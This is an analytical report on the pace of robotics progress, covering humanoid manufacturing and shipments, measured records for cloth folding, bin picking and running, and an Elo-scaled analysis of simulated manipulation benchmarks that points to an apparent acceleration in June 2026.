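A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. To build 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need roughly 110 million square feet of factory space, about 20 times the size of Tesla's Texas plant.

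Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can by then do most manual tasks. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Past emergencies suggest a higher range of 10 to 30 million. During the Second World War, for example, American fighter production went from growing by a factor of 1.25 a year to growing by a factor of 2.8. But governments could order whole industries to convert during those emergencies, and they may not do so for robots.

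These estimates suggest roughly how long deployment would lag behind capability. Billions of people do physical work. If manufacturers reached 10 million humanoids a year in 2030 and doubled output each year after, they would build the billionth in 2036. Even after a sudden jump in capability, then, manufacturers would need years to build enough robots, though far fewer than the growth rate of industrial arms implies. The lag could be shorter still, because Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots helping to build robots.

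### Humanoid shipments in 2026, and who buys them

Humanoid shipments have kept growing quickly since that report. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's latest count as more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. The third quarter alone roughly equals all of 2025, for which Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times that of 2025. At that rate, shipments double about every seven months, so the trend has slowed a little at most.

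Other counts make the level of humanoid robot shipments more uncertain. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, against Counterpoint's 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance put shipments by Chinese vendors alone at more than 30,000, as ChinaTechNews reports. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). The growth rates agree better than the levels do. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that shipments rose from 5,100 a year earlier to 19,100, a factor of 3.7, and Counterpoint's factor is close to 4. At these rates, shipments double every six or seven months, so an error of a factor of two in the level shifts a projection by only about half a year.

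Revenue is a useful check on production counts because it gives more weight to higher-priced robots. It has grown at different rates at the two largest manufacturers. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, almost four times its average for a half-year in 2025. Unitree's revenue for the first nine months rose by only 56%. Because Unitree also sells quadrupeds, this figure doesn't show how much its humanoid prices fell, but it does show that revenue can grow more slowly than the number of units.

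The larger doubt is about how buyers use the robots. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performances, or to research and producing training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, such as shop work, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues.

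Some of these purchases may speed up progress later. A humanoid used to record training examples does no useful work for a customer, but the data may help another robot do so. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment and research within five years, and its earlier forecast had logistics, manufacturing and the car industry taking 72% of installations in 2027. The share of those three sectors would have to grow very quickly to reach that level. The International Federation of Robotics does not expect mass adoption of humanoids as general helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term. It represents many makers of conventional industrial robots, which may influence its view, but sales so far support it.

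About 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, based on Counterpoint's shares. Factories installed about 80 times as many conventional industrial robots over the same six months, if the federation's forecast for the year is right.

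## The same physical tasks attempted in different years

Comparing results on a task that researchers attempted both before and after 2022 shows what robots can do more directly than production counts or price indexes. Three tasks have long enough records for this comparison: folding cloth, picking mixed objects out of bins, and moving on two legs. For each one, we can ask how long robots took to double their speed and sometimes their odds of success.

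### Folding cloth

Cloth is hard for robots because it has no fixed shape. By 2010, standard factory techniques could fold a towel that started in a known position. The difficulty was getting a towel out of a heap and into that position. Ness (2010), in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, describes how Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and their colleagues at Berkeley did this with a two-armed robot. The robot picked up a towel and turned it slowly in front of a pair of cameras until it found two neighboring corners. Then it folded the towel on a table, smoothing it after each fold. It succeeded in all 50 trials, on towels it had not seen before.

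It was also slow, taking about 20 minutes a towel according to Michigan Public (2015). Much of that time went on computation. University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) explains that the robot worked out the towel's shape by matching two images pixel by pixel, which took two or three seconds for each viewpoint. It needed many viewpoints, so finding one corner could take five minutes, and then it had to find the other. Abbeel's group later tried a simpler method. The robot looked only at the cloth's outline and lowest point, and ruled out the possibilities that didn't fit. By 2015 it could fold a towel in a minute and a half.

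The next good measurement dates from August 2022, four months before RT-1. For *SpeedFolding*, Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a single T-shirt. From an overhead image, the network chooses two points to grip and a move, such as flinging the cloth open or dragging it to remove wrinkles. Once the network classifies the cloth as smooth enough, the robot folds it along lines specified by a person. Choosing a move takes about an eighth of a second, so computation no longer made folding slow.

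Here are the main results since 2010, with times averaged over successful folds where the researchers reported them that way:

| Year | System | Items | Time per item | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Berkeley towel folder | Unfamiliar towels | 20 min | 50 of 50 |
| 2015 | Same laboratory | Towels | 90 s | Not reported |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | Unfamiliar towel | 59 s | 13 of 15 |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | Unfamiliar T-shirt | 141 s | 12 of 15 |
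| 2025 | DYNA-1 | Napkins | 100–125 s | 99.4% |
| 2026 | ACT-2 | T-shirts in unfamiliar homes | 139 s | 309 of 312 |
| 2026 | Gobano's laundry robot | Towels | Not reported | 99.5% |

Towel-folding speed doubled about every 2.8 years on average between 2010 and 2022, but the doubling time was 16 months up to 2015 and about 12 years after that. This would make sense if most of the early gain came from cutting computation time, which can't fall below zero. Clothes-folding speed improved later. Avigal and colleagues put earlier complete systems, the latest from 2016, at three to six folds an hour. SpeedFolding reached 31 an hour with a familiar T-shirt, which implies a doubling time of roughly two years.

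The best documented result since then comes from Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026). Sunday is an American start-up that makes a wheeled home robot called Memo, and ACT-2 is the robot policy that controls it. In July 2026 the company reported 785 attempts to fold clothes of nine types, in sizes from XXS to 8XL, in homes that were not in the training data. Memo succeeded 99.1% of the time.

Memo folded T-shirts hardly any faster than SpeedFolding, the 2022 system. It averaged 139 seconds per shirt, while SpeedFolding took 141 seconds with an unfamiliar one. If failed attempts count as lost time, Memo was about 25% faster, which implies that folding speed doubles every 12 years. According to Epoch AI, a system from the American company Dyna Robotics folds shirts of different sizes and fabrics at roughly 40 an hour. SpeedFolding folded 41 an hour in 2022 when it knew the shirt's dimensions beforehand.

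This comparison is somewhat unfair to Memo, which also had to take each garment from a pile or basket and stack it afterwards, whereas SpeedFolding began with one crumpled shirt on a table. Home robots also have less need for speed, because they can work while their owners are out. Still, there is no sign in these figures that folding sped up more quickly after 2022. A forecaster using only the recent window would project slower gains in speed than one using the whole record since 2010.

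Reliability shows a very different trend. The odds of folding an unfamiliar T-shirt rose from 4 to 1 in 2022 to 103 to 1 in 2026, doubling about every 10 months. That is close to the 8.5 months that Yang and colleagues estimated for simulated tasks. But the 2022 figure comes from only 15 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for that year's success rate runs from 52% to 96%. Even if the 2026 figure is exactly right, the doubling time could be anywhere from 7 to 21 months.

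No comparable rise occurred before 2022. The 2010 robot succeeded in all 50 of its trials, while SpeedFolding failed in 2 of 15 trials with a towel. Over those twelve years, the robots became faster but may have become somewhat less reliable.

Robots can also fold a wider range of items now. The Berkeley robot folded towels, but Michigan Public noted that it could still fail on a bundled-up sock. SpeedFolding needed 20 extra training images before it could tell when a towel was flat. ACT-2 handles most common clothes with no extra training for a new home, although Sunday left socks and underwear out of the test, saying that people usually pair or sort them.

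Results from homes are also starting to appear. Sunday put Memo in 20 homes in the fall of 2026, where it handled 1,860 garments, as 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. It worked without a human operator 99.8% of the time. If garments took as long as they did in July, the robots worked for about 72 hours and people controlled them for about nine minutes. The average intervention lasted just under three minutes, so there were probably about three. The 99.8% figure isn't a success rate, though, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without anyone stepping in.

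Simple flat items show much less change within the recent period. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that in 2025 a robot running Dyna's DYNA-1 policy folded more than 700 napkins (Epoch AI says more than 850) in 24 hours, at 60% of human speed and with a success rate above 99.4%. Late in 2026 a robot from the French start-up Gobano folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours, succeeding 99.5% of the time at 68% of a worker's throughput (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). The comparison is loose because the companies and items differ, but we'd expect a bigger gap after a year and a half if progress had been similar to that seen with T-shirts.

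Cloth folding has probably had a trend break in how reliably robots handle unfamiliar clothes, but not in how fast they fold. One usable measurement from 2022 and one from 2026 are too few to tell whether the break came in 2022 or later.

### Picking objects from bins

Amazon ran a robot picking contest from 2015 to 2017 because it could move warehouse shelves automatically but still needed people to take goods off them. In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 specified products from the compartments of a shelf. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, got ten of the twelve. The organizers estimated that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour with a failure rate of 16%, while a person doing a harder version of the job picked about 400 an hour.

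A year later the winning robot, from Delft, picked about 100 items an hour and failed about as often. At that rate of improvement, speed would double roughly every eight months, during a period that long-window forecasters describe as slow. The contest was also harder, with more crowded compartments. In 2017 Amazon made the task harder again by including products that the teams first saw less than an hour before their run, so the results from the three years aren't directly comparable.

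The Dex-Net project at Berkeley instead simulated grasps on thousands of digital objects, calculated which ones would hold despite small errors, and trained a network on millions of the resulting images. *Dex-Net 4.0*, published in 2019, used one arm with a suction cup and another with a two-fingered gripper, and chose between them for each grasp. It cleared bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects at more than 300 picks an hour, with more than 95% reliability.

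The rates of 30 picks an hour in 2015 and 300 in 2019 come from different tasks, so treating them as a trend would be misleading. The Amazon robots had to find a particular product on a crowded shelf and avoid dropping the others, while Dex-Net could take whatever was easiest to grip from an open bin. Some of the tenfold increase came from the easier task, and nobody has measured how much.

By early 2026, Amazon's Vulcan was close to human speed at each operation and called for a person in the rare cases it couldn't handle, according to Epoch AI. If "close to human speed" means roughly 400 picks an hour, the rate has risen by only about a third since Dex-Net 4.0 in 2019, a doubling time of more than 15 years. However, speed may be the wrong measure once robots get near the human rate. A robot that works through the night already handles more goods than a person on one shift, so an operator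 gains more from fewer failures than from faster picks.

Reliability seems to have kept improving at its old rate. The odds of a successful pick were about 5 to 1 in 2015 and at least 19 to 1 in 2019, so they doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's interviews with roboticists suggest that warehouse systems now succeed more than 99% of the time and possibly 99.9%. If the success rate in 2019 was 95%, the odds have since doubled every 15 months to three years. The old rate falls inside that range, but the modern figure comes from interviews and the task has changed twice, so bin picking gives no clear evidence for or against a break in the trend.

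Robots may have become faster more recently at a related task, sorting parcels. Epoch AI describes a one-hour demonstration in which a humanoid made by the American company Figure turned parcels so that a scanner could read them, about four times slower than an average worker. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* describes a later livestream in which Figure's robots sorted more than 28,000 parcels at close to human speed, which Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, puts at about three seconds per parcel. The gain looks large for such a short time, but Epoch AI and Adcock may be using different human speeds for comparison, so the two results don't give a reliable rate of improvement. There is no version of this test from before 2022.

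### Walking and running

Honda's ASIMO was the best-known humanoid of the 2000s. It walked at 1.6 km/h when Honda introduced it in 2000, ran at 6 km/h in 2005 and reached 9 km/h in 2011, so its speed doubled about every four and a half years. ASIMO was impressive on flat, prepared floors, but these were very different from the places where one might want to send a robot instead of a person.

DARPA, the US military research agency, tested robots in rougher conditions in its Robotics Challenge, a response to the Fukushima nuclear accident, where robots could do little to help. In the finals, in June 2015, each robot had an hour for eight tasks: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, doing a surprise task, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. The robots relied heavily on remote operators, but the connection was deliberately unreliable,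 so the robots also needed some autonomy.

Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Its robot had wheels at the knees and could kneel and roll across flat ground, so it didn't have to walk much of the course. Many of the other robots fell, some while opening the door or getting out of the vehicle, and only one got up by itself.

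The contest shows that progress before 2022 was sometimes fast. At the trials in December 2013, teams had 30 minutes for each task, or four hours for all eight. Eighteen months later, they had one hour for the whole course. No one appears to have rerun the 2015 course with current robots, so it gives a rate of progress only for the period before 2022. A rerun would be an unusually good test because the course combines walking with handling objects and has a fixed score.

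Races provide the most useful results for the recent period. In April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, an average of 7.9 km/h. It followed a human runner who wore a tracking device, while operators steered most of the other robots by remote control. Only six of the 21 robots that started the race finished it.

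The winner in April 2026, a robot from the phone maker Honor, steered itself and finished in about 50 minutes, less than the human world record of about 57. It averaged around 25 km/h, double the winning speed about seven months earlier. Average speed over 21 kilometers is a better measure of a working machine than top speed because it also depends on batteries, overheating and falls.

Times for the 100-meter sprint help to date the change. Cassie, a two-legged robot without a torso or arms from Oregon State University, ran the distance in 24.7 seconds in 2022. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025, the winning time was 21.5 seconds. By December 2026, as DeGeurin mentions in passing, robots had outsprinted Usain Bolt, whose record is 9.58 seconds. Sprint speed was therefore doubling about every 16 years from 2022 to 2025, and every 14 months or less since then.

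Progress in running speed seems to have accelerated in 2025 or 2026, not in 2022. Measuring from 2022 mixes three slow years with one very fast one, while measuring from 2025 gives a very high rate based on only two data points. Passing Bolt's speed also doesn't show how close the series is to leveling off, because human speed isn't a physical limit for a machine with motors and with wheels or legs of whatever size its builders choose.

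This break is probably also weak evidence about physical work. Robots usually learn to run by trial and error in simulation, without the web data and human demonstrations used to train pretrained policies, and researchers had this method working on four-legged robots by 2019. Builders can also design a robot specifically for the race, with longer legs, stronger motors and better cooling.

Epoch AI gives some reasons why moving around has turned out to be easier for robots than handling things. A robot that is 10 centimeters off course can still cross a room, but the same error makes it miss a glass. Moving around also involves no delicate contact forces, and movement skills learned in simulation carry over more reliably to real robots. Simulation works much less well for cloth. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), an account of an open project to fold T-shirts, says that simulators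 can't faithfully reproduce how fabric crumples and slides, so the team had people demonstrate the task on real robots.

### How far to trust the comparison

All three tasks have a record because people kept trying them, and people tend to keep trying tasks that are going well. Nobody can calculate a doubling time for assembling IKEA furniture, for example. Epoch AI found that the closest attempt was a robot that held planks of a single type while a person did all the screwing. If we could include every task that researchers attempted once and dropped, the average pace since 2000 would look slower. The recent pace would probably look slower too, so leaving those tasks out doesn't obviously favor either forecast.

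Laundry has further advantages. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) cites the roboticist Ayanna Howard as saying that dropping a garment rarely damages anything. The robot can also stay in one place while people bring the clothes to it. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at folding shirts may be much further from 99% at washing glasses, where a failure can mean broken glass. The commercial record before 2022 is worse than the research record suggests. The company behind Laundroid, a $16,000 folding machine from Japan, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate showed its machine at several trade fairs but never delivered it.

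Differences in hardware are at least as troublesome. *SpeedFolding* came out in the same month as *A Data-Centric Approach For Dual-Arm Robotic Garment Flattening* (2022), whose robot needed about 220 seconds just to recognize and flatten a garment. With this system as the 2022 measurement, the record for folding speed would show a clear improvement instead of no change. At the other extreme, IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes a purpose-built system from the German start-up Sewts that a Bavarian laundry had used since November 2022. It fed 500 to 600 textiles an hour into folding machines, about ten times SpeedFolding's rate with towels. The machines did the folding, so the jobs aren't identical, but the gap between two systems from the same year is far larger than any change in speed since.

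Selected videos have probably distorted the recent record more than the old one, since far more companies now want to impress investors. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, complains that outsiders usually can't tell how many attempts a demonstration took or under what conditions. Sunday responds by stating the range of conditions and the amount of extra training before the test, fixing the scoring rules, and publishing a video of every attempt. This is much better than publishing only selected clips, but the company still chose the task and graded its own robot.

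Money is the hardest difference to correct for. Avigal and colleagues gathered their training data in about 20 hours, and the robot practiced by itself for 16 of them. Sunday raised $165 million in 2026. Some of the improvement in folding between those two results therefore reflects a far larger budget, and a forecaster who projects the recent rate also assumes that budgets will keep growing.

The Hugging Face project is an example of what a smaller team can do with the new methods. It adapted freely available pretrained policies using eight pairs of robot arms and 131 hours of demonstrations. Its first two policies failed every time they had to spread out and fold a crumpled shirt. After the team improved the data and the training, its best policy succeeded in 90% of 20 attempts, half of which began with the shirt already laid flat. SpeedFolding started from a crumpled shirt every time and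 succeeded in 93% of attempts with its familiar T-shirt and 80% with an unfamiliar one. With so few trials, these rates are statistically indistinguishable. On this evidence, a modest project in 2026 could fold a T-shirt about as reliably as a modest project in 2022.

Someone who believes in a trend break can reply that the old methods would not have produced Sunday's result even with ample funding. Sunday's own tests offer some support for this. The company gave several versions of its policy the same final training but different amounts of pretraining on recordings of people doing household tasks while wearing sensors. With no pretraining, the policy succeeded 96% of the time in the settings it had trained in and 14% of the time in new ones. With an eighth of the pretraining data, success in new settings rose to 90%, and with all of it, to 100%. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

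The policy without pretraining resembles the single-task policies from before 2022. If the result holds for other tasks, it would explain why reliability with unfamiliar clothes has improved so much while folding speed hasn't. But Avigal and colleagues tested SpeedFolding only in their own laboratory, so there is no 2022 result to compare with Sunday's success in unfamiliar homes. Even for unfamiliar clothes, there are only two data points, one from August 2022 and one from 2026. The rule for choosing a window also requires an estimate of how much progress varies from year to year, which two or three points can't provide.

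## Simulated benchmarks of learned robot control since 2022

Simulation offers far more data than the few physical tasks that researchers have repeated over the years. In a simulated benchmark, the robot policy receives computer-generated images of virtual objects, and a physics engine computes how its movements affect them. Researchers don't have to reset the table or repair the arm, so they can run thousands of trials from identical starting positions.

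Yang and colleagues pooled 395,092 of these trials, covering 44 policies and four benchmarks. Their study is the most direct measurement of how fast capability has grown since 2022. It is also the source of the claim that in June 2026 the best policies began to improve about ten times as fast.

### The four benchmarks

LIBERO, from 2023, has one arm do 40 short household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. SimplerEnv, from 2024, simulates two real laboratory robots, including the one on which Google trained RT-1. RoboTwin 2.0, from 2025, has a pair of arms do 50 tasks, each in a clean scene and a randomized one.

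RoboDojo is the newest and hardest of these benchmarks. It gives two robot arms 42 tasks in five groups (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Generalization* tasks take place among up to 25 distracting objects and under changing light. *Memory* tasks depend on something the robot can no longer see, such as which kind of object a conveyor belt has carried away. *Precision* tasks include pushing tubes into narrow holes, and *Long-Horizon* tasks string many steps together. The eight *Open* tasks come closest to testing transfer of any in these benchmarks, because the robot gets no demonstrations of them but has practiced the necessary skills in other tasks.

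Developers can train on 100 demonstrations of each of the other 34 tasks, about 21 hours of data in total. A policy then attempts every task 50 times. Its success rate counts only finished tasks, while its score also gives credit for partial progress. Because the main test layouts are public, Chen and colleagues also run each submitted policy on hidden layouts to catch any policies tuned to the public ones.

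### Putting the benchmarks on one scale

Scores of 97% on LIBERO and 20% on RoboDojo can't be compared directly, because the benchmarks may differ in difficulty. If the same policies average, say, 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and the gap shows by how much. Yang and colleagues could use this method because 25 of their 44 policies had been tested on at least two of the benchmarks.

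Their model is

log(P/(1 − P)) = (capability + offset − difficulty)/c

where P is the policy's expected score on a task, the logarithm is natural, and c is about 173.7. *Capability* is the policy's general level. The *offset* is how much better or worse it does on one benchmark than that level suggests, for example because its developers tuned it for that benchmark. *Difficulty* belongs to the task. The constant c puts everything on the Elo scale, so that 120 more points double the odds of success.

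The top-rated policy, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite from the company X Square Robot, has a capability of 2078 and an offset of 117 on RoboDojo. RoboDojo's median task has a difficulty of 2250, so the right-hand side is (2078 + 117 − 2250)/173.7, or −0.32. This gives odds of 0.73 to 1 and an expected score of 42%. Without the offset, the expected score would be 27%.

To test the scale, Yang and colleagues hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark, refitted the model and predicted the missing results from the policy's other benchmarks. Over 61 such cases, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for guessing the average of the other policies. The scale therefore captures something that carries over between benchmarks, though its error is not small.

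Scores on the two one-armed benchmarks predict each other well, as do scores on the two two-armed benchmarks, but prediction from one type to the other is weaker. Predictions for the two-armed RoboTwin from the one-armed LIBERO alone missed by 12.9 points, while guessing the average would have missed by 10.1. The study's longest comparison, between RT-1 and the current leaders, depends on this weaker prediction, because RT-1 has scores only on the one-armed SimplerEnv and the current leaders have scores only on two-armed benchmarks. Only three of the 44 policies have scores on both SimplerEnv and a two-armed benchmark.

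The common scale also shows how quickly the benchmarks became obsolete. Yang and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another.

| Benchmark | Released | Arms | Difficulty of median task | Months until saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 1 | 1024 | At most 12 |
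| SimplerEnv | May 2024 | 1 | 1471 | 7 (Google robot), 21 (the other robot) |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | June 2025 | 2 | 1524 | 0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized | June 2025 | 2 | 1932 | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 2 | 2250 | Not yet |

Any given policy's odds of success are about 1,200 times lower on RoboDojo's median task than on LIBERO's. A forecaster who followed only the newest benchmark would see low scores almost every year and might conclude that robots weren't improving.

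### The pace before and after June 2026

Yang and colleagues measured the progress of the field as a whole with a line through all 44 policies. They also measured progress using only the twelve record holders, the policies that were more capable than any released before them.

| Policies | Period | Points a year (95% interval) | Odds of success double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | December 2022 to October 2026 | 171 (116–238) | 8.5 months |
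| All | Before June 2026 | 107 (39–178) | 13.5 months |
| All | Since June 2026 | 608 (194–1,004) | 2.4 months |
| Record holders | December 2022 to October 2026 | 117 (89–264) | 12.3 months |
| Record holders | Before June 2026 | 69 (54–232) | 20.8 months |
| Record holders | Since June 2026 | 727 (536–1,323) | 2.0 months |

The tenfold speed-up is the ratio of the last two rows. The corresponding ratio for all policies is a little under six.

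To date the break, Yang and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the twelve record-holding policies, trying the bend at each of the ten policies between the first and the last. The line fitted best with the bend at G0.5, which the company Galaxea released on 16 June 2026. Its typical error was 14 points, against 71 for a straight line. They repeated the search on 1,000 random samples of the benchmark tasks. G0.5 was best in 48% of the repeats, and two policies released within a month of it were best in most of the others, so the estimated break falls in June or July.

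The repeats show that the date doesn't depend much on which tasks the benchmarks contain. But every repeat used the same twelve policies, so the repeats can't show whether several strong policies appeared close together by luck.

Raw scores, which don't depend on the Elo model, also show a speed-up. On RoboTwin's randomized tasks, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year after the benchmark's release, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. The best score on RoboDojo doubled from 21% to 42% in the benchmark's first four months.

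### How the choice of period changes the forecast

RoboDojo is the only one of the four benchmarks left to forecast. The table shows when the best policy would have a 50% chance of succeeding at RoboDojo's median task, and when it would saturate the benchmark, if progress continued at the average pace of different periods. Every figure comes from Yang and colleagues except the last saturation date, which comes from extending the same line.

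| Period used for the pace | Points a year | Even odds on the median task | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since June 2026 | 727 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Last three months | 828 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| Last six months | 555 | March 2027 | February 2028 |
| Last twelve months | 316 | June 2027 | January 2029 |
| Since December 2022 | 117 | March 2029 | Mid-2033 |

The projection in the first row starts from the release of WALL-OSS-1.0-lite in October and the next three start from late November, so the three-month pace gives a slightly later date despite being faster. The main forecast is September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028. That interval assumes the pace since June will hold and doesn't account for a possible return to the older pace.

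The last row comes from a straight line fitted to all twelve record holders. An exponential curve fitted to the same twelve reaches the median task in January 2027 instead of March 2029.

Yang and colleagues also made a forecast from policies' levels on RoboDojo itself, including their offsets. The best level has risen by 877 points a year since the benchmark came out, and at that rate RoboDojo would be saturated in June 2027. They warn that progress can slow after a benchmark's first months. On RoboTwin's randomized tasks, the best level rose by about 200 points a year over 16 months. At that rate, RoboDojo would be saturated in 2029.

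Saturation is also a low standard, since a robot that fails half the time at a tenth of its tasks is no use in a warehouse. LIBERO is the only one of the four benchmarks on which the best policy has an expected score of 90% on 90% of the tasks. Reaching 99% on 90% of RoboDojo's tasks would require a capability of about 3,560, nearly 1,500 points above today's best. The best policy would reach that level in late 2028 at 727 points a year, but not until 2048 at 69 points a year. The pace measured before June 2026 therefore matters a great deal to anyone who doubts that the recent pace will last.

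### How solid is the tenfold speed-up?

The study can't show whether 2022 was a turning point. Its data begin with RT-1, and none of the four benchmarks existed before 2023. A system like the 2010 towel folder can't be run on them either, because it was built for a single job. The nearest substitutes for older systems in the data are ACT and Diffusion Policy, two methods from 2023 that Chen and colleagues place in the older tradition of imitation learning. They rank 42nd and 44th of 44. Their low ranks fit the view that pretraining helps, but they don't give a rate of progress for 2000 to 2022.

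Only a loose comparison with an earlier period is available, because the tasks have little in common. The best policies' odds of success doubled about every 21 months between December 2022 and June 2026, while the odds in bin picking doubled about every two years from 2015 to 2019. These rates don't suggest that the best policies improved much faster in the first three and a half years after RT-1 than the best picking robots had before it. The case for a much higher rate depends on results from mid-2026 onward.

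The old rate of 69 points a year is also doubtful because it starts from RT-1, whose rating of 1578 no policy in the study beat for almost two years. π0, an influential policy from October 2024, is rated more than 100 points lower. RT-1's rating may be high partly because Google trained the policy on the robot that SimplerEnv simulates. The offset is supposed to correct for such advantages, but it can't do so properly for a policy with results on only one benchmark. In that case, the model attributes 82% of the policy's distance from the average to general capability.

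The speed-up in June 2026 shrinks from tenfold to nearly fourfold if the earlier trend starts from Diffusion Policy instead of RT-1. Diffusion Policy came out in March 2023, three months after RT-1, and has a rating of 1188, so the rise from there to G0.5 is about 195 points a year. This rate and the fourfold figure are calculated from the published ratings, and Yang and colleagues don't report them. Because Diffusion Policy ran RoboTwin, starting there avoids the weak link between one-armed and two-armed benchmarks. But it has the lowest rating of all 44 policies, so this starting point makes the early years look about as fast as possible. The true factor probably lies between four and ten, as the factor of six for all policies does. With an old rate of 195 points a year, the 99% goal would be reached in about 2034.

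The recent rate rests on only eight record holders, released over just more than four months, a period that began at almost the same time as RoboDojo's release on 5 July 2026. A new benchmark with its own training data gives every laboratory a reason to tune for it. Four of the eight record holders, including the current leader, have results only on RoboDojo, so most of any gain from tuning would appear in the model as general capability.

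However, tuning is unlikely to explain the whole rise. RoboTwin had been out for more than a year when its scores jumped. Among policies tested on at least two benchmarks, the record still rose from 1821 for G0.5 to 2056 for the stronger version of PrismWAM, or about 690 points a year. PrismWAM's developers supplied its RoboDojo results themselves, so those results call for some caution.

Yang and colleagues compared a straight line with an exponential curve by predicting each policy's score from the others. Across all 44 policies, the curve had the smaller error, 156 points against the line's 170. Across the 31 policies released before July 2026, the line did slightly better, with an error of 154 points against 158. The older data therefore show no sign of a gradual acceleration that continued into the summer. Either a sudden break in the trend or a lucky run of releases would produce this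 pattern.

The comparison also shows that policies scatter widely around any trend, with a typical miss of 150 to 170 points, which corresponds to a factor of about two and a half in the odds of success. At 608 points a year, the field would have gained only about 200 points in four months, little more than a typical miss. The selection of policies adds to the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues chose the leaders on each benchmark, influential older policies and successive versions of the same families. Recent policies have had little time to become influential, so they are more likely than older ones to have been included because they scored well.

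Still, the best rating had never risen by more than about 120 points in a calendar year before 2026, and then it rose by 257 in four months. That rise would easily pass the rule for switching to a four-month window if someone had picked the date in advance. A line fitted to the policies released before April 2026 also underestimates the ratings of the 17 later ones by 162 points on average.

### Language models as robot controllers

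The fastest gains in simulation have come from language-model agents, whose benchmark scores were still very low in the spring of 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on RoboDojo with no robot-specific training for the evaluation. At each step, the model receives three camera images, the positions of the arms and a record of what it has done so far. It replies with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software then plans a path to the target, and the simulated robot follows it. Each attempt allows up to 100 steps. The model has no ready-made command for picking up an object and is not told where the objects are.

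OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, succeeded in 22.5% with the same set-up, a more than 30-fold increase in the odds of success. It beat all 40 trained policies then on the public leaderboard, the best of which succeeded in 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier frontier models had completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks in Anthropic's tests on LIBERO, a far easier benchmark.

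The lead changed quickly after that. *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首* (高, 2026) reported in early October that the world-action model VPP2 had taken first place using only RoboDojo's standard training data. Later that month, 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reported a higher score for WorldScape R²SI, a system on the benchmark's separate track for agents. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65%, according to an Anthropic figure that Yang and colleagues cite.

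| System | Type | Released or reported | RoboDojo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Language-model agent | April 2026 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Language-model agent | September 2026 | 29.0 |
| VPP2 | World-action model | October 2026 | 39.3 |
| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite | Vision-language-action model | October 2026 | 42 |
| WorldScape R²SI | Agent track | October 2026 | 46.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Language-model agent | November 2026 | 65 |

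Fable 5.2, the first major result after the study's data, provides a partial check on the break in June because Yang and colleagues didn't use its score to choose the date. They left it out of their fit because Anthropic has not published results for each task. Fable 5.2 scored 65%, and WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, which came out less than three weeks earlier, scored 42%. When the scores are converted to odds, Fable 5.2's is about 2.6 times as high, while the pace since June would have predicted about 1.2 times.

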